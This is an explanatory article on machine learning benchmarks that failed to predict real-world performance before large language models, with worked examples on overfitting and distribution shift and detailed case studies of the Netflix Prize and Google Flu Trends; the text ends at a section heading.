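# Benchmark success that did not carry over to real use: cases from before large language models

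## How a benchmark score can mislead about use

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The items might be correctly labeled photographs or recordings with transcripts. A program marks each system's answers and usually produces a single number, such as the share of correct answers. Benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s and became popular in the late 1980s, according to Moritz Hardt's 2025 essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Funders used them for a time to decide which projects to support. The case for a new method now rests largely on whether it beats the best earlier score, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

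Between about 2006 and 2021, several AI systems scored very well on a public test, sometimes above the human score. Some of them then made more mistakes in real use than on the test. Others never reached use, or their owners withdrew them. These cases predate the wide use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmarks still often fail to predict real-world performance.

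### Test sets, leaderboards and human scores

Developers cannot test a system on every input it might receive, so they test it on a sample and hope the sample is representative. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this as the reason for having benchmarks.

A developer usually starts with a large set of examples whose right answers people already know, and splits it at random into two parts. The model learns from one part, the training set. The developer then tests it on the other part, the test set, to see how it does on examples it has not seen in training. If the developer tested it on the training set instead, a model that had only memorised those examples would get a perfect score.

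According to statistical theory, the test set should be kept locked away until the end. Hardt points out in an essay that machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet, where anyone could score a model as often as they liked. Many benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public table that ranks the submitted systems. It often includes a human baseline, the score assigned to people on the same benchmark. That score depends on who those people were and how their answers were marked.

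This arrangement shows well which of two learning methods is better, but a hospital or a bank needs to know what will happen if it installs the model. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, compare evaluating a model to asking "Is this a good glass?", since a parent choosing a cup for a toddler and an employee pouring wine for the boss would answer differently about the same glass. They also reviewed 200 papers from leading computer vision and language processing conferences. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data of the same kind as the training data, and only 53 used any other kind (some did both).

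### What counts as failing to carry over

Deployment is the use of a system on real inputs by its intended users. A good score can fail to carry over to deployment in three ways, each requiring different evidence.

The simplest way a benchmark score can mislead is that the system makes errors more often in use than it did on the test. Showing this requires counting errors in both settings.

A system can also stay accurate without being useful. Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, notes that many researchers competed to build the best classifier for a standard set of mushroom data, with no visible effect on the study of mushrooms. Whether a score is good enough also depends on the task. She suggests that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom would want 99% or more.

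A company may never deploy a system that scores well on a benchmark. This shows that the score wasn't enough to get the system used, but not that the score was wrong, because a company can shelve an accurate model for reasons of cost or law. The survey *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) found practical obstacles at every stage between raw data and a working product, as well as problems with ethics, security and users' trust.

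Some failures have little to do with benchmarks. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sorts 283 reported failures of automated systems from 2012 to 2021 into categories that include poor robustness, unexpected interactions after deployment, and vendors overstating what a product could do. Where a vendor overstated, the test itself may have been sound.

### Three gaps between two scores

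Suppose a model does worse on new data than on the benchmark. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gave a way to break up the difference. (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.)

Call the original test set S, and call the new one S′. Behind each lies a distribution, which one can picture as an endless supply of items of the same kind in the same proportions. Call these D and D′. Write L for the model's error rate, so that L(S) is its share of wrong answers on the original test. Then, with the signs arranged so that a worse result comes out positive:

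L(S′) − L(S) = (L(D) − L(S)) + (L(D′) − L(D)) + (L(S′) − L(D′))

The bracketed differences on the right are, in order, the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap, and the sampling gap, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap. The equation is trivially true, since L(D) and L(D′) cancel, but it is useful because each gap has its own cause.

Suppose a team builds an app that names birds from photographs. The team tries several hundred versions on a test set of 1,000 photographs and keeps the best one, which gets 100 wrong. Birdwatchers then send in 1,000 photographs of their own, and the app gets 200 wrong.

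| Photographs | Error rate (invented) | Can the team observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| The original test set, S | 10% | Yes |
| The endless supply behind it, D | 12% | No |
| The endless supply of birdwatchers' photographs, D′ | 19% | No |
| The birdwatchers' 1,000 photographs, S′ | 20% | Yes |

The error rate has risen by 10 points. The adaptivity gap accounts for 2 of them (12 − 10), the distribution gap for 7 (19 − 12), and the sampling gap for 1 (20 − 19).

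The 2 points come from how the team chose a version. Among several hundred versions of about equal quality, a few will score unusually well on any particular 1,000 photographs by luck, and the team kept one of those. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it happens when developers inflate scores by choosing models through repeated scoring on the same test set.

In theory, the error could be far larger than 2 points. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) compares two situations with n test items and k models. If the developer fixes all the models before seeing any score, the error due to luck grows at most like √(log k / n). If each model can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow like √(k / n). For 10,000 items and 1,000 models, ignoring constants, these formulas give about 3 points and about 32 points.

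The 7-point rise in error comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data developers use to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. Say the app errs on 10% of photographs taken in daylight and 30% of those taken in poor light. One in ten of the original photographs was taken in poor light, so the overall error was 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. Birdwatchers go out early and late, and 45% of their photographs have poor light, so the error rises to 0.55 × 10% + 0.45 × 30% = 19%, although the app is no worse in either kind of light. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) calls the underlying problem "distributional concealment", meaning that an average hides the groups or settings in which a system does badly.

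Finally, a measured error rate can differ from the true one by chance. At a true error rate of 19%, a sample of 1,000 photographs would produce 190 errors on average, but it could easily produce 200. Larger samples reduce this variation. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 items, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way.

#### Which gap does the damage

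The team in the example could see only the 10% and the 20%, and they couldn't separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap with a single model. Recht and colleagues tested many models, from about a decade of research, on newly collected photographs. All the models lost accuracy, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but later models lost less than early ones. Adaptive overfitting would have produced the opposite pattern, because later models had presumably been tuned more against the old test set. The likely reason for the drop is that the new photographs were slightly harder.

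In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) applied the same formula to over 100 systems that answer questions about a passage of text. They too found no evidence of adaptive overfitting, though scores fell by as much as 17.4 points on average when the passages came from a different source. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) reports that an analysis of more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, also found little severe overfitting. It cites one explanation from Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, that a leaderboard only has to track the best score so far, which is much easier than giving an accurate answer about every submission.

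Distribution shift looks like a much larger problem than repeated use of the same test. The common suspicion that reuse has made large public benchmarks unreliable has surprisingly little support. The available evidence relies on the assumption that later models had more tuning, and most of it concerns image classification, one reading test and contests on a single website.

#### Shortcuts

A distribution gap can be much wider than in the bird example if the model has learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but not in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the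 same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned only the positions.

The held-out test could not have exposed this, because a random split puts the same accidental pattern into both the training and test data. A model that uses the pattern therefore gets the same score as one that recognises stars. Animals also use accidental patterns. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that appeared to find their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, despite having poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint.

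### Four causes the formula leaves out

The formula compares two error rates, so using it means assuming that the error rate is the right thing to measure. It has no term for what people do with the answers.

Benchmarks very often score a proxy metric, an easily scored stand-in for the outcome people want. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, hold that every metric is a proxy, and give the example of English hospitals in the 2000s, when the government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals responded by making patients wait outside in queues of ambulances, or by putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said that they had been. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles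 Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A proxy can also mislead when no one cheats, because a model can improve on the scored quantity without improving the outcome.

A human baseline can also be too low or too high. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found flawed human baselines in SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. On one task, people answered only 100 questions, about 3% of the test, while the machines answered all of them. On another, the workers earned $3.60 an hour, which Tedeschi and colleagues suspect partly explains their poor results. On a third, the "human" answer was the majority vote of five people, which raises the baseline because a group's vote is usually more accurate than its average member.

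Even a fair baseline may be the wrong standard for a particular use. Wagstaff gives the example of a neighbour who runs two miles to fetch a doctor for a sick child. The neighbour has to be fast enough to get the doctor there in time, but doesn't need Olympic speed.

Conditions can also change after the test. One could count this as a distribution gap that opens slowly, but the formula compares two fixed sets of data, and a good retest this year is weak evidence about next year. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) tracked a rule for predicting which borrowers would default, using 92,258 personal loans from a British bank between 1993 and 1997. The rule stayed the same, but its error rate rose because the customers changed. Updating the rule in time was difficult because the loans ran for 24 months, so the bank could not be sure who had repaid until two years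 after lending. By the time it had full results for its first 5,000 customers, it would have been dealing with roughly the 40,000th, and an elaborate model had begun to lose its advantage over a simple one.

Finally, a model is used as part of a workflow, which tests usually leave out. A smoke alarm may detect smoke almost perfectly in the laboratory, but if it also goes off whenever someone fries onions, the household will take out the battery and the alarm will no longer detect anything. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that standard evaluations consider only an input and a correct answer, leaving out the people who act on the output and any effect their actions have on later data. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of present-day tests, which provide little evidence of how people adopt AI tools, work around them or ignore them.

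### Eight cases, 2006–2021

Each date below is the year of the contest, launch, partnership or headline result with which the case opens.

- 2006: the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict how customers would rate films.
- 2008: Google Flu Trends, which estimated levels of flu from web searches.
- 2010: ImageNet classifiers, which name the main object in a photograph.
- 2014: face recognition with deep neural networks, which matches photographs of the same person.
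- 2016: speech recognition, scored on recorded telephone calls.
- 2016: reading comprehension, scored on questions about Wikipedia passages.
- 2012: IBM Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments.
- 2016: medical image readers and hospital risk scores, which flag signs of disease or patients in danger.

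## The Netflix Prize and the winning model Netflix did not deploy

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post and recommended films by predicting how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give each one. On 2 October that year it published about 100 million customer ratings and offered $1 million to anyone who could predict ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. More than 50,000 people took part. A team reached the target in 2009 and was paid the prize, but Netflix never deployed the winning model.

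### How Netflix scored the entries

Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, count 100,480,507 ratings from 480,189 users on 17,770 films. Most users had rated only a small part of the catalogue, so almost 99% of the possible user-film pairs had no rating.

Netflix set aside the last nine ratings from each user, or fewer from people who had rated fewer than 18 films, and split them at random into three parts. Contestants got one part with the ratings included, for practice, and had to predict the ratings in the other two, the quiz set and the test set, which held about 1.4 million each. A public leaderboard showed quiz set scores, but the prize depended on test set scores, which Netflix kept secret. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) explains that this stopped teams from gaming the contest by learning about the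 quiz set through repeated submissions.

The score was the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)² )

Here N is the number of ratings, and Σ means adding up over all of them. Because the errors are squared, one error of two stars adds as much to the total as four errors of one star. Predicting each film's average rating would have scored 1.0540 on the quiz set. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the test set, which put the target at 0.8572.

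On 26 July 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, submitted predictions with an RMSE of 0.8567 on the test set, 10.06% better than Cinematch. Twenty minutes later, a larger coalition called The Ensemble submitted predictions that also scored 0.8567. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos had the slightly lower error, 0.856704 against 0.856714, but the rules counted only four decimal places, so the scores tied and the earlier submission won. The RMSE had fallen by slightly less than a tenth of a star in three years.

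Adaptive overfitting does not explain why Netflix left the winning model unused. The winners did use the leaderboard to tune their model, as *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) describes. The team knew how widely the quiz ratings varied, so from the score of any set of predictions it could work out how closely those predictions followed the hidden ratings. It used this to decide how much weight to give each model. Töscher and colleagues estimated that the tuning would make their quiz score look better by less than 0.001. Their improvement over Cinematch was 10.09% on the quiz set and 10.06% on the secret test set, so almost all of it was real.

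### How the winning model worked

Much of a rating depends on how well people like the film in general and how harshly the user rates, rather than on whether the film suits that user. Koren gives the example of a user called Joe and the film *Titanic*. The average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more, and Joe gives 0.3 less than most people. The baseline prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

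Matrix factorisation adds a term for the match between the person and the film. It gives every film a short list of numbers, and every user a list of the same length. To predict a rating, the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Suppose *Titanic* has the numbers (1.0, 0.2) and Joe has (−0.5, 0.5). The sum is (1.0 × −0.5) + (0.2 × 0.5) = −0.4, and the prediction drops from 3.9 to 3.5. Nobody tells the program what the numbers mean. It adjusts them until the predictions fit the known ratings, and one of them may end up tracking something like romance. (These numbers are invented, and some of the real models used several hundred per film.)

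A restricted Boltzmann machine is a neural network with two layers. The visible layer holds a user's ratings. Each unit in the hidden layer switches on with a probability that depends on those ratings, so the pattern of hidden units roughly summarizes the user's taste. The network then uses that pattern to compute the probability that the user would give one, two, three, four or five stars to a film they haven't rated.

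The winners blended these with many other methods, taking a weighted combination of the predictions. If one model's prediction is half a star too high and another's is 0.3 stars too low, their average is only 0.1 stars too high. Blending therefore works best when the models make different mistakes. Töscher and colleagues trained some models past the point where they scored best individually, because the worse versions improved the blend. The final entry combined about 800 sets of predictions.

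### Two algorithms that Netflix deployed

Netflix did use some of the work from its million-dollar contest, though headlines such as FlowingData's *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) can give the impression that it used none. The contest also had yearly progress prizes of $50,000. The 2007 winners spent more than 2,000 hours on a blend of 107 sets of predictions that improved on Cinematch by 8.43%, and they gave Netflix their code.

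*Netflix Recommendations* (Amatriain and Basilico, 2012), by two Netflix engineers, describes how the company picked out the two best methods in the blend. Matrix factorisation had an RMSE of 0.8914 by itself, the restricted Boltzmann machine had 0.8990, and a simple blend of the two had about 0.88. Netflix had to rework both methods because they were built for 100 million ratings and it had more than 5 billion, with new ones arriving all the time. It then put both into production, and they were still in use in 2012.

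Netflix did not deploy the ensemble that won the grand prize in 2009. Amatriain and Basilico give two reasons. Netflix had tested some of the new methods on past data, and the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". The company had also shifted its focus away from predicting ratings because its customers were moving from DVDs to streaming.

### Whether Netflix's reasons hold up

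Amatriain and Basilico published neither the size of the extra gain nor the cost of the engineering, so outsiders can't check the first reason directly, but the contest scores make it believable. Two algorithms had already lowered the error from 0.9525 to about 0.88, roughly three-quarters of the way to 0.8567. Getting the rest would have meant running hundreds more. Töscher and colleagues describe ten sets of predictions that each required 34 separately trained models, which they ran on a cluster of 34 computers.

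Töscher and colleagues report that 18 sets of predictions, rather than all 800, were enough to pass the 10% mark on the quiz set. But 11 of those 18 were themselves blends of other models, so using only 18 would have saved Netflix less work than it appears.

Netflix's earlier publicity is hard to reconcile with this. Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009) reports that, on the day of the award, the company said the 10.06% improvement meant twice as much customer satisfaction with its recommendations. If that were true, even the last quarter of the gain should have been worth some effort. The 2012 account seems more trustworthy, since a company has little reason to falsely claim that it didn't use something it paid for.

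Before Netflix moved to streaming, customers chose DVDs days before watching them. They chose carefully because an exchange took more than a day, and they gave Netflix no feedback except perhaps a rating. With streaming, a customer could try several films in an evening, and Netflix could see which ones they finished. Viewing records could then replace star ratings as the main evidence of what people liked.

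Streaming doesn't fully explain the decision, though. It began in 2007, when the contest was only a few months old. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that Netflix was still using algorithms from the contest to predict star ratings in 2015. By then the predicted rating was one of several facts the site could show beside a title, along with others such as awards and cast. A better prediction still had some value to Netflix, but much less than in 2006.

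In 2017 Netflix replaced stars with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on its streaming service, although Associated Press' *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away* (2017) notes that its DVD customers kept stars. In a test with hundreds of thousands of members, thumbs had brought in 200% more ratings. Ryan, in *Should retailers ditch five star ratings*, says that people also awarded stars as if they were critics, giving documentaries five stars and then watching more lowbrow comedies. A model that predicted every rating perfectly would therefore have recommended the documentaries.

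### How a lower error can give a worse list

Amatriain and Basilico call RMSE a "proxy question" for the quality of the recommendations. It was a proxy even when customers rated films honestly, because a recommender has to rank films and RMSE doesn't measure how good the ranking is.

Suppose a user would give a thriller 5 stars, a comedy 4 and a western 3. Two invented predictors make these guesses:

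| Film | Actual rating | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 5 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Comedy | 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Western | 3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| RMSE | | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Predictor A is off by 1.1, 0 and 1.1 stars, so its mean squared error is 2.42/3, or about 0.81, and its RMSE is about 0.90. Predictor B is always one star too low, so its RMSE is 1. Predictor A's RMSE is 10% lower, the improvement for which Netflix offered the million dollars, but it ranks the films in reverse order. If the site can recommend only one film, it would show the western under Predictor A and the thriller under Predictor B.

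Feuerverger and colleagues list results for simple models as well as the famous ones. On the contest's practice set, predicting each film's average rating gives an RMSE of 1.0528. Adding a correction for how generously each user rates lowers it to 0.9841, an improvement of 6.5%. The correction shifts all of a user's predictions by the same amount, so the model still ranks the films in the same order for everyone.

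Koren improved the baseline much further by correcting for the date, changes in a user's mood, and how many films the user had rated that day. Its RMSE on the quiz set fell to 0.9278, well below Cinematch's 0.9514, even though it had no term for whether a film suited a user's taste. Koren warns that such a model can't produce personal recommendations on its own, however accurate it is.

Adding only the number of films a user rated that day reduced the baseline model's error from 0.9555 to 0.9278. Koren's theory is that people who rate many films in one sitting mostly remember the ones they loved or hated, so the count gives some information about which films they chose to rate. But a website choosing what to recommend tonight can't know how many films the customer will rate on some later day. Most of the benefit disappeared once Koren added the count to a full model, so it doesn't explain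 much of the winning score.

*An Analysis of Probabilistic Methods for Top-N Recommendation in CF* (2011) notes that researchers had commonly assumed small gains in RMSE would lead to better lists. Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin (2010) tested this assumption in *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks*. They point out that many commercial sites show a few top recommendations and never display a predicted rating. The better test is therefore what share of a short list the user likes, and what share of the films the user likes appear in it. They found that improvements in RMSE did not carry over to these measures. They also tested a simple method, PureSVD, that treats every missing rating as a zero. Zero is an absurd guess at how many stars someone would give, but the method became widely used for making lists.

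This is partly because people don't choose films to rate at random. The contest scored predictions only for films that a user went on to rate, most of which the user had already decided to watch. A recommender has to choose from the whole catalogue, including films the user would not have picked.

### Testing recommendations on real customers

By 2015 Netflix judged its recommendations mainly by A/B tests, experiments that randomly assign customers to different versions of a service. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain that each test usually ran for two to six months. The company compared how many people in each group cancelled and how many hours they watched. If half the customers in a test stayed subscribed, Netflix needed about 2 million in each group to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in that share.

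Engineers therefore still began with offline tests, which score an algorithm on records of what customers did. The Netflix Prize was a test of this kind. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that Netflix relied heavily on offline tests "for lack of a better option", but that they predicted A/B test results less well than the company wanted. An offline test assumes that customers would have watched the same things whatever the site had shown them. A new algorithm that recommends very different films gets little credit, because customers could not have played recommendations they never saw.

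People's judgement of recommendations did not reliably predict A/B test results. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt show two lists of titles similar to the series *House of Cards*. People often prefer the list that includes the original British version because it looks more relevant, but the other list, which leans more on popular titles, did better in the A/B test.

The mismatch between offline tests and real use got worse when Netflix adopted deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. *Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) reports that some of the new models were far better on past data, but in A/B tests the gain sometimes vanished, and in rare cases the new model did worse than the old one. Steck and colleagues blame this partly on offline tests that reward short-term behaviour such as clicks and plays, when the company wants people to be satisfied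 over the long term. A more powerful model can get better at predicting clicks and plays without making people more satisfied.

Netflix kept using offline tests, but it repeatedly revised its measures after seeing A/B results. It also added a little randomness to what customers saw, so that its records would include films the old algorithm wouldn't have shown. Deep learning eventually brought large improvements both offline and online. It seems a company can reduce the mismatch between offline and online results if it has millions of customers to experiment on. The Netflix Prize contestants had no customers to test on and could only improve their score on the measure they were given.

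### What Netflix got for its money

Reed Hastings, then the head of Netflix, said the company got much more than its money's worth from the contest, according to Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009). His claim is plausible, although he had an obvious interest in making it. Netflix paid a $50,000 progress prize and got the code for two algorithms that it used for years. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimate that recommendations and personalisation save the company more than $1 billion a year. Nobody has worked out how much of that comes from the contest, but even 0.1% would cover the grand prize in a year.

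The contest also created a privacy problem that Netflix hadn't planned for. Researchers showed that someone might be able to identify individual customers from the supposedly anonymous ratings, and Netflix cancelled a second contest because it feared legal trouble.

The wider field probably gained more than Netflix did. Koren calls the science of recommender systems "a prime beneficiary", because the contest brought in new people and a rare public dataset. The contest's methods have also lasted. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) showed that years of apparent progress on MovieLens 10M, a different collection of film ratings, had come from comparing new methods with badly tuned old ones. The best of the new methods, from 2017, had an RMSE of 0.7634. Carefully tuned matrix factorisation scored 0.7633, and adding other ideas known for almost a decade brought it down to 0.7485.

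That comparison also relies on RMSE, so it can't show that the old methods make better lists. Netflix's later experience is more useful evidence, but it is mixed. Steck and colleagues found that restricted Boltzmann machines were hard to adapt to tasks other than predicting ratings because their training was unstable. But well-tuned simple models remained competitive with deep learning when the only data were records of which users had watched or rated which films. Deep learning did better once Netflix added other information, such as the time of day.

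## Google Flu Trends and its overestimates

Google Flu Trends estimated how much flu there was in the United States from people's Google searches. Google put the estimates online in November 2008, so anyone could compare them with the official figures. The system had matched past flu seasons very closely, but it missed the start of a pandemic in 2009, and in January 2013 its estimate was more than double the official one. Google closed the public service in 2015.

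The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, produces the official flu figures. Each week, nearly 3,000 health-care providers report how many of their patients have an influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or a sore throat. Collecting the reports takes time, so the CDC publishes the percentage of patients with such an illness one to two weeks late. Google aimed to estimate the same percentage with a delay of about a day.

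### How Google picked 45 searches out of 50 million

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how a team, nearly all of them at Google, took the 50 million most common US search queries from 2003 to 2008. They treated each exact string of words as a separate query, so "flu indications" and "indications of flu" counted as two. For each query, they calculated its weekly share of all searches in a region, rather than a count, so that growth in the use of Google wouldn't look like an epidemic.

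The researchers next tested each query separately against 128 weeks of CDC figures for each of nine regions. A program fitted a simple model to 96 of the weeks, used it to estimate the other 32, and repeated this until it had left out every week once. It then measured the correlation between the estimates and the CDC figures, which is 1 when two series rise and fall exactly in step. A query's score was roughly its average correlation over the nine regions. In all, the program fitted 450 million models.

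The team ranked the queries by score and tried adding together different numbers of them, starting from the top. The top 45 gave the best fit. All 45 were about flu or a related illness, but 19 of the next 55 were not. Number 81 was "oscar nominations", and the list also included searches about high school basketball. Both topics are popular in winter, when people also catch flu.

The final model had one variable:

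logit(P) = β0 + β1 × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that match one of the 45 queries, and ε is the error. Logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), which keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. The team fitted the constants β0 and β1 to 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions). If β1 were 1, doubling a small Q would roughly double P. The model has no term for the time of year or for how much flu the CDC had recently reported.

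The team had kept back 42 more weeks of data, from March 2007 to May 2008, for a final test. In those weeks, the correlation between the estimates and the CDC figures averaged 0.97 across regions, and the lowest for any region was 0.92.

### Chance matches and the limits of correlation

When someone picks a few search queries out of millions, some may fit the past by luck. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, illustrates the problem with a test that an unrelated candidate passes one time in 10,000. If a researcher ran this test on 10,000 candidates unrelated to the outcome, one would pass on average. If the researcher ran it on 50 million unrelated queries, about 5,000 would pass. Castle's remedy is a stricter test. If an unrelated query passed only once in 50 million tries, the average would fall back to one.

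The correlation a query needs to pass the stricter test depends on the amount of independent data. With 128 independent weeks of normally distributed random data, the cut-off is about 0.46, so luck alone could hardly produce a correlation near 0.9. But flu levels are usually close to the previous week's, and they rise and fall every winter, so 128 weeks of flu figures contain much less information than 128 independent measurements. If they contained only as much information as 20 independent measurements, the cut-off would be about 0.91, and roughly one useless query in the 50 million would match the flu figures that well. The final model's average correlation on the weeks used to build it was 0.90.

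Ginsberg and colleagues made chance matches less likely by favouring queries that tracked flu well in all nine regions. This doesn't help much against queries that merely rise and fall with winter, because winter comes to all nine regions at once. Testing on the 42 held-out weeks couldn't reveal these shortcuts because those weeks included another ordinary winter.

Correlation is also a poor measure of accuracy because it ignores the overall level. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, point out that estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, calculate that even in the 2012–13 season, the worst in the system's history, Google's estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the CDC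 figures.

### The missed start of the 2009 pandemic

A new H1N1 flu strain, known as swine flu, reached the United States in the spring of 2009. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and the CDC, found that the correlation between Google's estimates and reported flu-like illness fell to 0.29 in the pandemic's first wave, from March to August. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of doctor visits nationally that spring, while Google's estimate peaked at 1.5%. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, but Google's estimate for New York State never went above 1.4%.

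The choice of queries helps explain the miss. Cook and colleagues found that 42% of the model's search volume came from queries about complications of flu, including the misspelling "pnumonia", and only 2% from queries containing the word "flu". During the pandemic, people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less than the model implied they would, given the amount of flu, but searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the CDC figures. David Lazer, whose team studied the system's errors, called it "part flu detector, and part winter detector" in Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*.

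In September 2009 Google launched a revised model that used about 160 queries, with most of the search volume coming from queries about flu symptoms. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC figures for the first wave of the 2009 pandemic. But Google had used data from that wave to build the model, so the correlation is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be in later outbreaks.

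Olson and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in the CDC figures that the estimates account for. The original model had an R² of 0.91 in the years Google used to build it and 0.64 afterwards. For the revised model, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.73. Google also replaced the old model's past estimates with the revised model's, which made the system's past performance look better than it had been.

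### Overestimates from 2011 to 2013

The revised model erred in the opposite direction. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Few people noticed at first because there was little flu in the winter of 2011–12. In the first week of 2012, the estimate was 2.86% and the CDC figure was 1.74%. The estimate was more than 60% too high, but the difference was only about one percentage point.

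Google Flu Trends' estimates were much worse the next winter. *Google Disease Trends*, an update by Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google, gives an estimate of 10.56% for the week of 13 January 2013, compared with a CDC figure of 4.52%. The gap between the two peaks was smaller, because the CDC figure had peaked earlier, at 6.1% in late December.

By Olson and colleagues' measure, Google's estimates put the start of the flu season eight weeks too early in both 2011–12 and 2012–13, and the 2012–13 peak three weeks too late. Copeland and colleagues say that Google cared mainly about when a season started and peaked, and less about its size, but these timing errors make that a weak defence.

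Copeland and colleagues admit that Google had also left the 2009 version of the model unchanged because it seemed to be working, although Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated its models every year.

### News coverage or changes to Google search

Google blamed news coverage for the overestimates. Copeland and colleagues suggest that heavy coverage of flu in 2012–13 led worried people to search for it when they weren't ill, a risk Ginsberg and colleagues had warned of in 2009. Google already had filters to remove sudden jumps in searches, because jumps caused by news stories usually lasted three to seven days, but this time searches stayed high all season. Google also knew that publicity could affect its data, because when the New York Times printed one of the system's secret queries at launch, searches for it rose immediately.

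Lazer and colleagues doubt that news coverage was the main cause. It can't easily explain the errors of 2011–12, which were also large relative to the amount of flu. They add that the press had covered bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 at least as heavily, and that the revised model did fairly well in those periods. Google had built the revised model partly on data from those periods, which weakens the second argument.

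They point instead to Google's constant changes to its search product. In June 2011 it began suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever or cough. Suppose 2% of patients have a flu-like illness, and Google's suggestions lead each of them to make two matching searches instead of one. Q doubles, and if β1 is close to 1, the estimate rises to about 4% even though no more people are ill. Google may therefore have been changing the input to its own model, whereas distribution shift usually comes from a change in the outside world.

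The evidence for this is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with Google's errors. The new features might well have encouraged these searches, but worried readers of the news might also have made them.

Lazer and colleagues also blame "big data hubris", the assumption that a very large dataset can replace careful measurement rather than add to it. Google had billions of searches, but it had not collected them to measure flu. The CDC had a much smaller dataset that measured doctor visits directly, and Google ignored the CDC's new reports during the flu season. Google's errors lasted for weeks, so if its estimate had been too high two weeks earlier, it was probably still too high. Even late CDC reports would have revealed this.

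Google's own figures suggest several causes. Copeland and colleagues retrained the same kind of model on data up to 2012, and its estimate for the week of 13 January 2013 fell from 10.56% to 8.21%. That removed about two-fifths of the excess, so the model's age was part of the problem. A method that gave each query its own weight brought the estimate down to 5.82%, still above the CDC's 4.52%. Outsiders can't determine how much each cause contributed because Google never published the full list of queries. It feared people would search for them out of curiosity and spoil the estimates.

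### A simple forecast from the CDC's own figures

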